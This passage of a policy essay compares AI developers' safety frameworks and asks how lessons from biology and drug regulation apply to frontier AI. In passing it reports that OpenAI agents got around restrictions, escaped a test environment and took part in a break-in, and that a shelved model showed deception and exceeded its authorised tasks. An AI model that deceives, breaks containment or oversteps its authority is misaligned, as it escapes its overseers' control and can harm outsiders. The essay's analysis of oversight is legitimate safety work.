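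Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, or will have one very soon, and no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops development while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the company that stopped will no longer be able to do useful safety research. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, concludes in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to make a commitment it wouldn't keep. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change in Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their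 own.

That verdict on Anthropic is fair, but the change weakens the case for replacing prediction with testing. Frequent testing protects people only if the results lead to action. If-then commitments were meant to settle a company's response in advance. Without a fixed response, a company that crosses a threshold has to decide what to do while its competitors are catching up. This competitive pressure is a reason to put the response into law, which would bind every company. Anthropic itself thinks it would be best for third parties to decide whether each frontier developer's case for safety is good enough.

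OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of these areas needs safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what they should be. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach.

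*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the 2025 revision's attention to misaligned models in internal use, but objects that the revision doesn't say how confident OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, saying it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, since the old framework's top level described a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

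The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" and lower alert levels that should trigger before a model reaches a critical level. The company reviews a written argument for safety before releasing a model that has reached a critical level. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the company extended this review to large-scale internal use.

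| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action before release | An internal model that poses much greater risks than earlier ones | Critical ability in one of three areas | Large-scale internal use of a model that could greatly speed up AI research |
| Promised action | Publish an analysis of the risks within 30 days of that judgement | Safeguards during development | Review of a written case for safety |
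| Weakened or dropped | The promise not to train without adequate safeguards; the sixfold buffer | Persuasion as a tracked risk; requirements may change if a competitor's safeguards are weak | Numerical testing intervals, which the 2024 version included |

Of the three frameworks, only OpenAI's clearly sets a requirement for training itself. The other two mostly take effect when a company starts using a model internally, after the stage when OpenAI's agents first got around their restrictions.

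### An alarm at OpenAI

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its Critical level after tests of an upcoming model, Astra, showed large gains in hacking ability within a few days. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

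OpenAI published this the day after reaching its conclusion. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools and set up monitors to read the model's reasoning during training and testing. It also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security standards. None of these steps required anyone to predict the jump. The phrase "cannot rule out" also means that doubt about a test result counts in favour of caution.

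However, this happened less than three weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, had only a High rating for cybersecurity. So a model can take part in a real attack while rated below the level at which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development. The agents' skill and gaps in the test environment both affected what they could do in July, but a capability threshold measures only skill.

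### Measuring a speed-up at Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a harder test of the approach because it measures the pace of progress. Models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also cross it if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the previous rate, plausibly because of automation. This second standard is demanding, because if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, which combines bigger training runs with better methods, a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain.

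In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below an earlier version of this threshold, but admitted that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and more subjective. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. By August, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), models scored so high on Anthropic's best task-based tests that the tests could no longer be used to distinguish a capable model from a more capable one.

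In November, people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, a speed-up of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's unpublished figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, took METR's evidence to show that Anthropic had crossed it by the time she wrote.

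On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had seen in current models. Zinner defends relying on expectations because by the time a faster trend shows up in benchmark scores, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic had also acknowledged that it noticed a significant past acceleration only after it happened.

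The reasoning is sound, but the company still ended up relying on a prediction in one of the best-documented attempts to replace prediction with measurement. Outsiders can't easily check that prediction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the evidence could help other developers go faster.

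Anthropic had also changed the definition on 8 July, a week before the date at which METR thinks its models may have qualified. Under the new wording, a model does not cross the threshold if AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stays flat. The company says it wants to detect runaway acceleration, which a flat trend doesn't show. This seems reasonable, but a developer that writes its own threshold can always find a reasonable argument for moving it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects companies to move a threshold when crossing it looks harmless, and to act as though a model had crossed it when the model is obviously dangerous. The November declaration counts slightly against his cynicism, since Anthropic could have kept waiting for firmer evidence.

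### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

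This is good evidence that a test can stop a release even when stopping is expensive. OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a very competitive market, and it didn't need to foresee the model's faults before training to do so.

But the test worked at the end of development. A model weeks from launch has been through most of its training, and employees may have been using it for some time. The decision doesn't show what GPT-6.1 Astra did inside the company before then, how many people used it or what it had permission to do. That matters a great deal for a model with these faults, because an agent that exceeds its authority can do more damage with access to source code and training systems than on a customer's website. If the monitoring OpenAI announced in August also covered GPT-6.1 Astra, someone had a chance to catch such behaviour early, but if it didn't, the release tests may have been the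 first serious check.

### How much does a clean result prove?

One successful attack is enough to show that a model can hack. A developer needs many trials to put an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves, because even a hundred honest answers don't show that it never lies.

If a model fails at a rate p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n. So 1,000 trials without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials if the model never fails, or about 47,000 if it fails once. If a company's agents carried out a million tasks a week, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean 100 failures a week.

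A developer can run 30,000 trials by testing a thousand copies of a model side by side. Making the trials representative is much harder. Thirty thousand small variations on 50 scenarios mostly provide information about those 50 scenarios. The formula also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in actual use. If it behaves well only when it recognises a test, more trials will give its developer false confidence.

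Repeating a test after retraining is also less informative than running it the first time, because a developer that retrains a model until it passes can't easily tell whether it has removed the fault or only taught the model to pass those tests.

### What tests miss

Tests of a model's abilities have the opposite weakness, because a low score may reflect a poor test. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it probably hadn't underestimated its models by much. But a test result is a lower bound on what a model can do, and a determined attacker may find a better method than the testers.

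Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists further limitations. Models might have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes, and their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Sudden change is the hardest of these to address with a testing schedule, because the alarm levels calculated earlier assume steady doubling, and no interval between tests is short enough if an ability can appear all at once.

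Testing also can't begin until there is a model to test. Developers can test checkpoints during pre-training, but a reassuring score at that stage is weak evidence of what the model will be able to do after later training. During reinforcement learning, the model already takes actions, often with software tools, so it may do harm before its next test. Developers therefore have to decide how to contain a model before they have any test results from it.

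The safeguards that a threshold triggers can also fail, so the threshold is of limited use if nobody checks that they are working. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests.

### Developers' replies

Developers know about most of these problems and have changed their methods in response. One change is to treat serious doubt as a reason to act, as OpenAI did in August. When Anthropic found it hard to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not that model had crossed the threshold. Acting on doubt makes sense when the safeguards are easy to adopt. It would be much harder to sustain if developers had to stop training, because there would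 soon be doubt about every capable model.

Since 2024, Anthropic has also required its staff to make a positive case for safety using the best evidence available at the time, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance, which may miss new dangers or be needlessly strict. The company concedes that developers may differ widely on what counts as a good argument. Its report in August was 186 pages long, and a regulator would find it harder to judge a report like that than to check a test score.

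The most ambitious reply is to slow progress until testing can keep up. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the arithmetic supports him. If ability doubled every eight months instead of every four, the model at 60% of a threshold would take about six months to cross it, and a test every six months would be just in time.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, but he wants laws that include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic has already delayed training, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced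 AI models to improve safety*. These steps go further than its 2026 policy requires, but the company can resume whenever it likes, and its delay does not slow a competitor whose models are approaching the same thresholds.

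## How have other fields regulated research whose results could not be foreseen?

Like AI developers, researchers in other fields have needed containment before they had any results. Biologists faced this problem when they began moving genes between species, and again when they began altering dangerous viruses. Drug companies face it whenever they first give a new compound to a person. Some rules in these fields depend on an estimate of risk, while others protect people even if that estimate is badly wrong.

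### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from two species and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into a bacterium. Some feared they might accidentally turn a harmless gut microbe into one that caused disease, and that it would escape the lab. Nobody had seen this happen or could say how likely it was.

In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and everyone observed it. About seven months later, some 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with suitable barriers in place.

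Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, wrote that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They admitted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They sorted experiments into four classes, from minimal to high risk, based on the biological materials used, and did not give a probability for any of them. DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, was more likely than frog DNA to carry hidden viruses that could infect people, so they called for stricter containment for it. They put off a few experiments, including any that copied the genes for toxins.

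The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's biomedical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in 1976. The lowest level of physical containment, P1, meant working in an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. At the highest, P4, scientists worked through gloves built into airtight cabinets. The guidelines also required biological containment, which meant using microbes that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. Most experiments used K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Researchers could weaken it further by making it sensitive to sunlight and dependent on nutrients scarce in nature, as Talbot explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

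These barriers worked the same way whatever gene the bacterium carried. Scientists needed their rough estimate of risk only to decide how many barriers to use, and they started with more than they expected to need.

NIH then loosened the rules quickly. In June 1977, a workshop of experts concluded that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. NIH lowered many containment levels in December 1978 and then revised the guidelines about every three months. In July 1981 it exempted work with K-12, the host in about 80% of studies according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982). By 1983, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant molecules over ten years, and Talbot reported that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard.

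The precautions caused some delay and a good deal of argument, and they required extra equipment. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council halted P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT for six months. A board that included a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business heard more than 75 hours of testimony, then let the research go ahead with a few added restrictions. These burdens were small compared with the epidemic the precautions were meant to prevent. But the good outcome doesn't prove that the precautions prevented anything, because there may never have been much danger.

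AI developers could also start with strict containment, gather evidence and relax the rules through a procedure written into them, but they would find it harder to do this as quickly. Most biologists used the same strain, so one finding about K-12 settled the safety question for most of the field. Frontier developers replace their models with more capable ones every few months, so evidence that last year's model was harmless does little to show that this year's is.

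Physical containment applies only partly to AI. A developer can cut a test environment off from the internet, but OpenAI's agents looked for a way out, which the E. coli strain K-12 never did. An escaped microbe also has to survive and infect someone before it can spread, which gives health officials some time. Anyone who steals a model can send copies around the world in hours, and nobody has a dependable way to make a model useless outside the laboratory.

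NIH enforced its guidelines through grants, so they bound only laboratories that took federal money. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, but none became law. Most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. A draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the rules to all biohazards, reduce paperwork for low-risk work, and cover privately funded research at any institution that receives NIH money. A similar condition on grants would have little effect on AI companies that pay for their own training runs.

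One rule from the existing guidelines would transfer easily to AI. Laboratories at the two highest biosafety levels must tell NIH immediately about even a potential exposure, according to NIH (2026). Most reportable incidents under the American state laws on AI, by contrast, involve actual harm.

### Making pathogens more dangerous

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that such a virus could escape and start a pandemic. After a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding in October 2014 for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. The pause stopped 21 projects, and NIH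 later allowed ten of them to continue.

Scientists tried to calculate the risk, but their estimates differed by a factor of at least three million. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used American accident records to estimate a 0.2% chance per laboratory per year that a worker would catch the virus. They put the chance that such an infection would spread widely at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying these gives a risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per year that a given laboratory would start a pandemic. Fouchier adjusted for the extra precautions in his own laboratory and concluded that an infection would spread beyond a worker less than once in 33 billion years.

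Neither estimate was careless, and both concerned a known virus in a known type of building. The two sides disagreed mainly about how far one laboratory's safeguards justified departing from the general record. Estimates for an AI model that no one has trained yet would rest on even less evidence.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a review of proposals that it could "reasonably anticipate" would create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that the department had not set a standard for what was reasonable to anticipate. Only a handful of projects went through this review.

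A broader policy followed in May 2024, but a year later, just before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a replacement. New restrictions were due within months of his order, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without any. Meanwhile, NIH and other agencies had suspended projects. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that there were 40 and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

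The United States Government (2026) finally issued the replacement on 20 July, describing it as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach." A list of dangerous pathogens is easy to check but omits any organism that its compilers didn't think of. The new policy covers every biological agent. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, helping it evade immunity and reviving an extinct one.

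Research that might produce such an outcome needs a recommendation from an independent review body. Experts must judge whether the outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but very unlikely. The policy covers more organisms than a list would, but it depends on experts forecasting each experiment's result.

Scientists' reactions suggest that the policy will be hard to apply. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told 虎嗅网's source that it could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology says it will hinder the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, and one of the society's officers would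 prefer investment in safer facilities and training.

The policy also covers unexpected results. If work turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist in charge must halt it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A laboratory that fails to recognise and report such a result can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. This rule would suit AI development well because it doesn't require anyone to predict a result, though someone still has to notice it. In June 2026, such a rule would have taken the decision to continue testing away from the OpenAI staff who found the agents' message board, provided it had defined the warning sign clearly enough.

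Governments again regulate mainly through public funding, so even within biology the ban does not cover privately funded research. It also mostly exempts purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous AI training run would need some authority other than its control of public funding, which is one of the difficulties with proposals to pause AI development.

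### First doses in people

A drug company tests a new compound on animals and then, in phases, on people. In Phase I, it checks for toxicity, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. In Phases II and III, it tests whether the drug is safe and effective in larger groups of patients. In the United States, the company needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the first human dose, so regulation begins during development, years before anyone can buy the drug.

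The German company TeGenero hoped that its antibody TGN1412 would treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis by activating T cells, a type of white blood cell. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. In March 2006, six healthy men at a London hospital received one five-hundredth of that dose, 0.1 milligrams per kilogram. Within 90 minutes all six were ill, and their organs soon began to fail. They survived after intensive care, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

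British regulators had approved the trial, and later found no error in manufacture or dosing that could explain the reaction. The mistake was relying on tests in monkeys. Later research found that some of their T cells lack the receptor the drug acts on, while the same type of cell in people has it. The 500-fold margin offered little protection because the animal tests could not reveal the harm at any dose.

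The British government asked a group of experts chaired by Gordon Duff to recommend changes. For high-risk drugs, the group wanted companies to consider the smallest dose expected to have *any* effect in people, as well as the largest that had seemed harmless in animals. A simple formula shows the difference this makes:

share of receptors occupied = C / (C + K)

The dose of TGN1412 produced a blood concentration about ten times K, the concentration that occupies half the drug's receptors, so the drug occupied about 10/11, or 91%, of them. For the drug to occupy only 10%, the concentration would have to be one-ninth of K, which means a dose about 90 times smaller.

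This method still requires researchers to estimate the drug's first effect, but not its danger. European guidelines adopted it in 2007 and also told companies to give the drug to one volunteer and wait before treating the next. In London, staff had dosed the men about ten minutes apart, too quickly to learn anything from the first man's reaction. A long enough gap would probably have limited the harm to one man instead of six, even with the same mistake about the dose.

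The new rules slowed first trials, but this drug could still be tested. Another company later began a trial of the same antibody at a thousandth of the 2006 dose, and the volunteers tolerated it.

Small first doses can't reveal a harm that takes time to build up. In a 2016 trial in Rennes, France, volunteers took single doses of the drug BIA 10-2474 without serious trouble. One man in a later group died after taking it daily for several days, and others went to hospital. European regulators revised their guidelines again in 2017 to cover repeated and rising doses in more detail.

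An AI developer could follow the same principle by first running a single copy of a new model, briefly and with few tools, and then adding copies, time and permissions in steps. This would limit the damage from unforeseen behaviour. But testing one copy would not have revealed what OpenAI's agents could do together, much as the single doses in Rennes did not reveal the effect of repeated ones.

The other difference is who can be harmed. A trial drug acts only on the volunteer who takes it, and the body eventually clears most drugs, but a model with internet access might harm outsiders on its first run. A small first exposure therefore protects outsiders only if the model also stays contained.

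### What each rule needed to know

| Rule | What someone had to estimate | What happens if the estimate is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 moratorium | Only that the danger was plausible | Research loses some months |
| Containment levels for recombinant DNA | Which experiments were riskier than others | Barriers are too strong or too weak until someone revises them |
| Funding ban on dangerous pathogen research | What an experiment is likely to produce | Useful work stops, or dangerous work goes ahead |
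| Halting and reporting a dangerous result | Nothing beforehand | The rule still works if staff recognise the result |
| First dose based on animal tests | How much a person can safely take | Volunteers are injured |
| One volunteer before the rest | How long a harm takes to appear | A delayed harm reaches the others |

Few of these rules required an estimate of the probability of disaster, but only the duty to halt and report required no forecast at all. Of the other rules, a moratorium requires the least knowledge, but someone eventually has to decide what evidence would end it. Berg and his colleagues proposed a conference and a research programme to supply that evidence.

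Rankings and waiting times are much easier to estimate than the chance of a catastrophe. An AI developer could reasonably rank a training run in which the model controls software tools as riskier than one in which it only predicts text. A suitable waiting time is harder to choose. OpenAI's agents were getting around their restrictions in May but did not break into Hugging Face until July, so a first week without an incident would have been poor evidence of safety.

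### Approval regulation

Drug law requires a company to run tests, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this approval regulation. The next step is usually sale, but it can also be a further stage of development.

A drug regulator's power to refuse approval changes what companies do long before the regulator makes a decision. The regulator usually demands stronger evidence than a company would, so the company runs more tests. A company with several drugs in development also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust, since most of its future profits depend on later approvals.

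Carpenter and Ezell doubt that this system currently fits frontier AI, partly because there is no clear product. A drug is a particular molecule, so results from thousands of patients are all evidence about the same product. But developers and their customers can fine-tune a model or connect it to new tools, and either change can alter the risk. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new model that needs a new approval, and how far incident reports about one version apply to another.

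The harms of AI are also less well known than those of drugs, and testers mostly look for dangers that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that financial institutions ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

TGN1412 complicates the contrast with medicine, because there too the standard tests missed the harm that mattered. Drug regulation coped because few people had taken the drug and the harm did not spread beyond them. Drug regulation may therefore depend less on having a complete list of harms than Carpenter and Ezell suggest, and more on keeping each step small. That makes their point about risks that spread more important. Hardly anyone would want to steal a drug that failed its trials, but a company that cancels a model's release still has a file that thieves could copy and use. Carpenter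 and Ezell therefore ask whether regulators should approve large training runs, or the running of large data centres, before there is any product to sell. OpenAI's research model would have needed approval under such a rule, but not under one that applied only to sales.

The remaining doubt is about the number of developers. In an earlier draft of *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) worried that a great many developers might build powerful models that regulators could hardly see. If one country required strict approval, some developers would also have a reason to move abroad, and models built there could still cause harm at home.

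Checking even well-known companies takes a large staff. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing similar exists for AI. Drug companies also don't always do the required tests. Five years after a group of drugs was approved in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised for them.

Carpenter and Ezell stress that approval could still work if a small number of large companies built the most capable models, regulators could detect big training runs, tests became good enough to support a decision, and countries had compatible minimum rules. The cost of training helps with the first two conditions, because few companies can afford a frontier run and data centre owners can see the computing power it uses. More efficient training methods make both harder to meet. Better tests are the hardest condition to meet,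 and Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of them perhaps the most important obstacle.

They suggest getting there gradually, through registration, incident reports and other light rules that help regulators learn what to look for. International agreement may also be more feasible than it seems. European drug regulation was once weaker than America's but became stricter over time, although one might have expected a race to the bottom.

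Learning gradually is risky, as Carpenter and Ezell admit, because the worst harms could come first and be hard to recover from. American drug law took decades to develop and often advanced after disasters. From 1906, the government could inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but it did not require companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug until 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed about 100 people.

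## What would precautionary rules for AI development look like?

A precautionary rule restricts an activity before anyone has shown that harm is likely. The American drug law of 1938 is an example, because it applies even to medicines that nobody has particular reason to think dangerous. Such rules appeal to people who doubt that AI developers can estimate the risks of their work. But "precaution" can mean either acting a little early or banning whatever nobody has proved harmless.

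### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle took hold in West Germany in the 1970s, when officials were dealing with acid rain and a polluted North Sea. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) notes that it now has more than 20 definitions and picks out three of increasing strictness.

The weak version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. They agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. A measure still has to be worth its cost, and the declaration leaves open who has the burden of proof.

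The strong version of the precautionary principle comes from a 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists at Wingspread, Wisconsin. They called for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, did not mention cost, and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity. An even stricter version bans an activity until science shows that the damage "will not occur". Kaivanto points out that this is a higher standard than a criminal conviction requires. No AI developer could meet it, because no number of successful tests can rule out a failure.

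Strong precaution places the burden of proof on those who oppose restrictions on AI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would place it on anyone who wants them. Either side can therefore prevail without evidence if it gets to decide who bears that burden.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that precaution is a general principle of international law and that the human right to life obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though its probability is unknown. They concede that the principle's exact legal content is still in dispute. Even if they are right, the duty could lead to different rules, such as compulsory tests or a total ban.

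### Deciding without probabilities

Suppose continuing some kind of AI development brings a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous. Restricting it brings no gain or loss in either case. The table also gives the regret for each outcome, which is how much better the other choice would have been.

| | If development is safe | If development is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | +10 (regret 0) | −1,000 (regret 1,000) |
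| Restrict | 0 (regret 10) | 0 (regret 0) |

A decision-maker who follows the maximin rule compares the worst outcome of each choice and picks the least bad, which here means restricting. One who follows minimax regret compares the largest regret each choice could lead to and picks the choice where it is smallest. That also means restricting, which has a largest regret of 10, compared with 1,000 for not restricting.

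The two rules can give different results. If the gain were 1,000 and the loss only 10, maximin would still favour restriction, because losing 10 is worse than gaining nothing, whereas minimax regret would favour going ahead. Maximin is therefore hard to defend as a general rule, since anyone who followed it consistently would turn down almost any worthwhile gamble.

The usual alternative is to weigh each outcome by its probability. If p is the chance that development is dangerous, going ahead breaks even when 10 × (1 − p) = 1,000 × p, which gives a p of 10/1,010, or about 1%. The 2022 tournament's two median forecasts of extinction fall on either side of that threshold. Going ahead has an expected value of about −20 using the AI experts' 3% and about +6 using the superforecasters' 0.38%. So expected value can't settle whether to go ahead if nobody can tell whether the true probability is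 above or below 1%.

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that regulators should use maximin when they can't quantify a risk. He says governments already act on such risks, including pandemics and climate change. He also considers experts' guesses about AI better founded than Narayanan and Kapoor do, because each part of the scenario has some precedent. Software already outperforms people at particular tasks, some AI systems have pursued goals their makers didn't intend, and invasive species have wiped out native ones.

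Those precedents are better support for taking the danger seriously than for any particular figure. Tokson also applies maximin only to "nontrivial" risks of catastrophe. This keeps the rule from forbidding everything, but someone must then judge which risks are trivial.

The table is open to challenge because it is based on the assumption that nobody can change how dangerous the technology is, a view that Amodei compares to rolling "grim cosmic dice". He thinks the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI. If he is right, there are more than two options, and going ahead slowly might be better than both options in the table.

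### When waiting pays

Waiting can be worthwhile even if going ahead now would bring a gain on average. With the same gain and loss and a 0.5% chance of danger, going ahead now is worth 4.95 on average. Suppose that a year's delay reduces the gain by 2 but lets researchers find out for certain whether the technology is safe. The developer then goes ahead only if it is safe, and the average result rises to 7.96 (99.5% of 8).

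The case for delay depends on the harm being irreversible and the delay bringing knowledge. If the harm were reversible, the developer could go ahead, see what happens and undo any damage. In this example, a year's delay would still be worthwhile if research exposed half of all dangerous technologies, but not if it exposed fewer than about 40%.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman built a fuller model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). A new technology improves faster than the old one, but it may be of a kind that leads to disaster, and industries that have adopted it may be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes the dangerous possibility less likely:

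μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀)

Here μ₀ is the initial probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate of disaster if it is, and μ(t) is the probability that it is dangerous after t years without a disaster. With an initial probability of 20% and a rate of 0.3, five years without a disaster lower the probability to about 5%. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. Unregulated companies adopt it too quickly because they don't bear all of the damage.

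Acemoglu and Lensman also found that faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's power, rapid progress means most of the benefits lie in the future, and an early disaster could prevent them. This runs against the common argument that society shouldn't delay something so valuable.

The model is about adopting a technology, though, so it fits development less well. Five years without incident are reassuring if the technology stays much the same, but the probability of danger could rise again with each new generation of AI models.

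In Amodei's view, the value of slowing down depends on how much researchers can learn in the meantime. In his September essay, he writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so he thinks researchers could now use the extra time well.

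If we wait for clearer dangers, they may become clear too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed powers to block dangerous releases but wanted to hold back stricter measures so as not to "get ahead of ourselves". By September he was calling for all frontier AI development to slow down.

### Red, amber and green

European industry groups have promoted a rival "innovation principle", under which lawmakers must fully assess how a rule would affect innovation. Kaivanto argues that this is compatible with weak precaution. A regulator can err by blocking something harmless or by allowing something harmful, and both principles require it to assess honestly the consequences of either mistake.

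His model compares the expected losses from wrongly blocking a technology and from wrongly allowing it. If wrongly blocking it would cause a far smaller loss, the regulator should show a red light. If wrongly blocking it would cause a far larger loss, the light should be green. In between, the regulator shows amber, which means letting limited work continue while watching it. The width of the amber range depends on how well scientists can tell harmful technologies from harmless ones. If they can't tell them apart at all, there is no amber range, and the light is red or green depending on which mistake would cause the larger expected loss.

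For work in the amber range, Kaivanto favours regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product for a limited time and on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision. These restrictions limit the damage if allowing the work turns out to be a mistake, just as treating one volunteer before the rest limits the harm in a drug trial.

This approach is sensible for a new lending app, but it has two weaknesses for frontier models. First, the expected loss from a mistake depends on its probability, which nobody knows. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 1,000, a 10% chance of danger makes the expected loss from wrongly allowing the work about 11 times as large as that from wrongly blocking it. At 0.1%, the expected loss from wrongly blocking it is about ten times as large. Second, a sandbox limits the damage only if the model stays inside, and OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment.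 Kaivanto himself warns that sandboxes have limits for general-purpose AI.

### From compulsory tests to a ban

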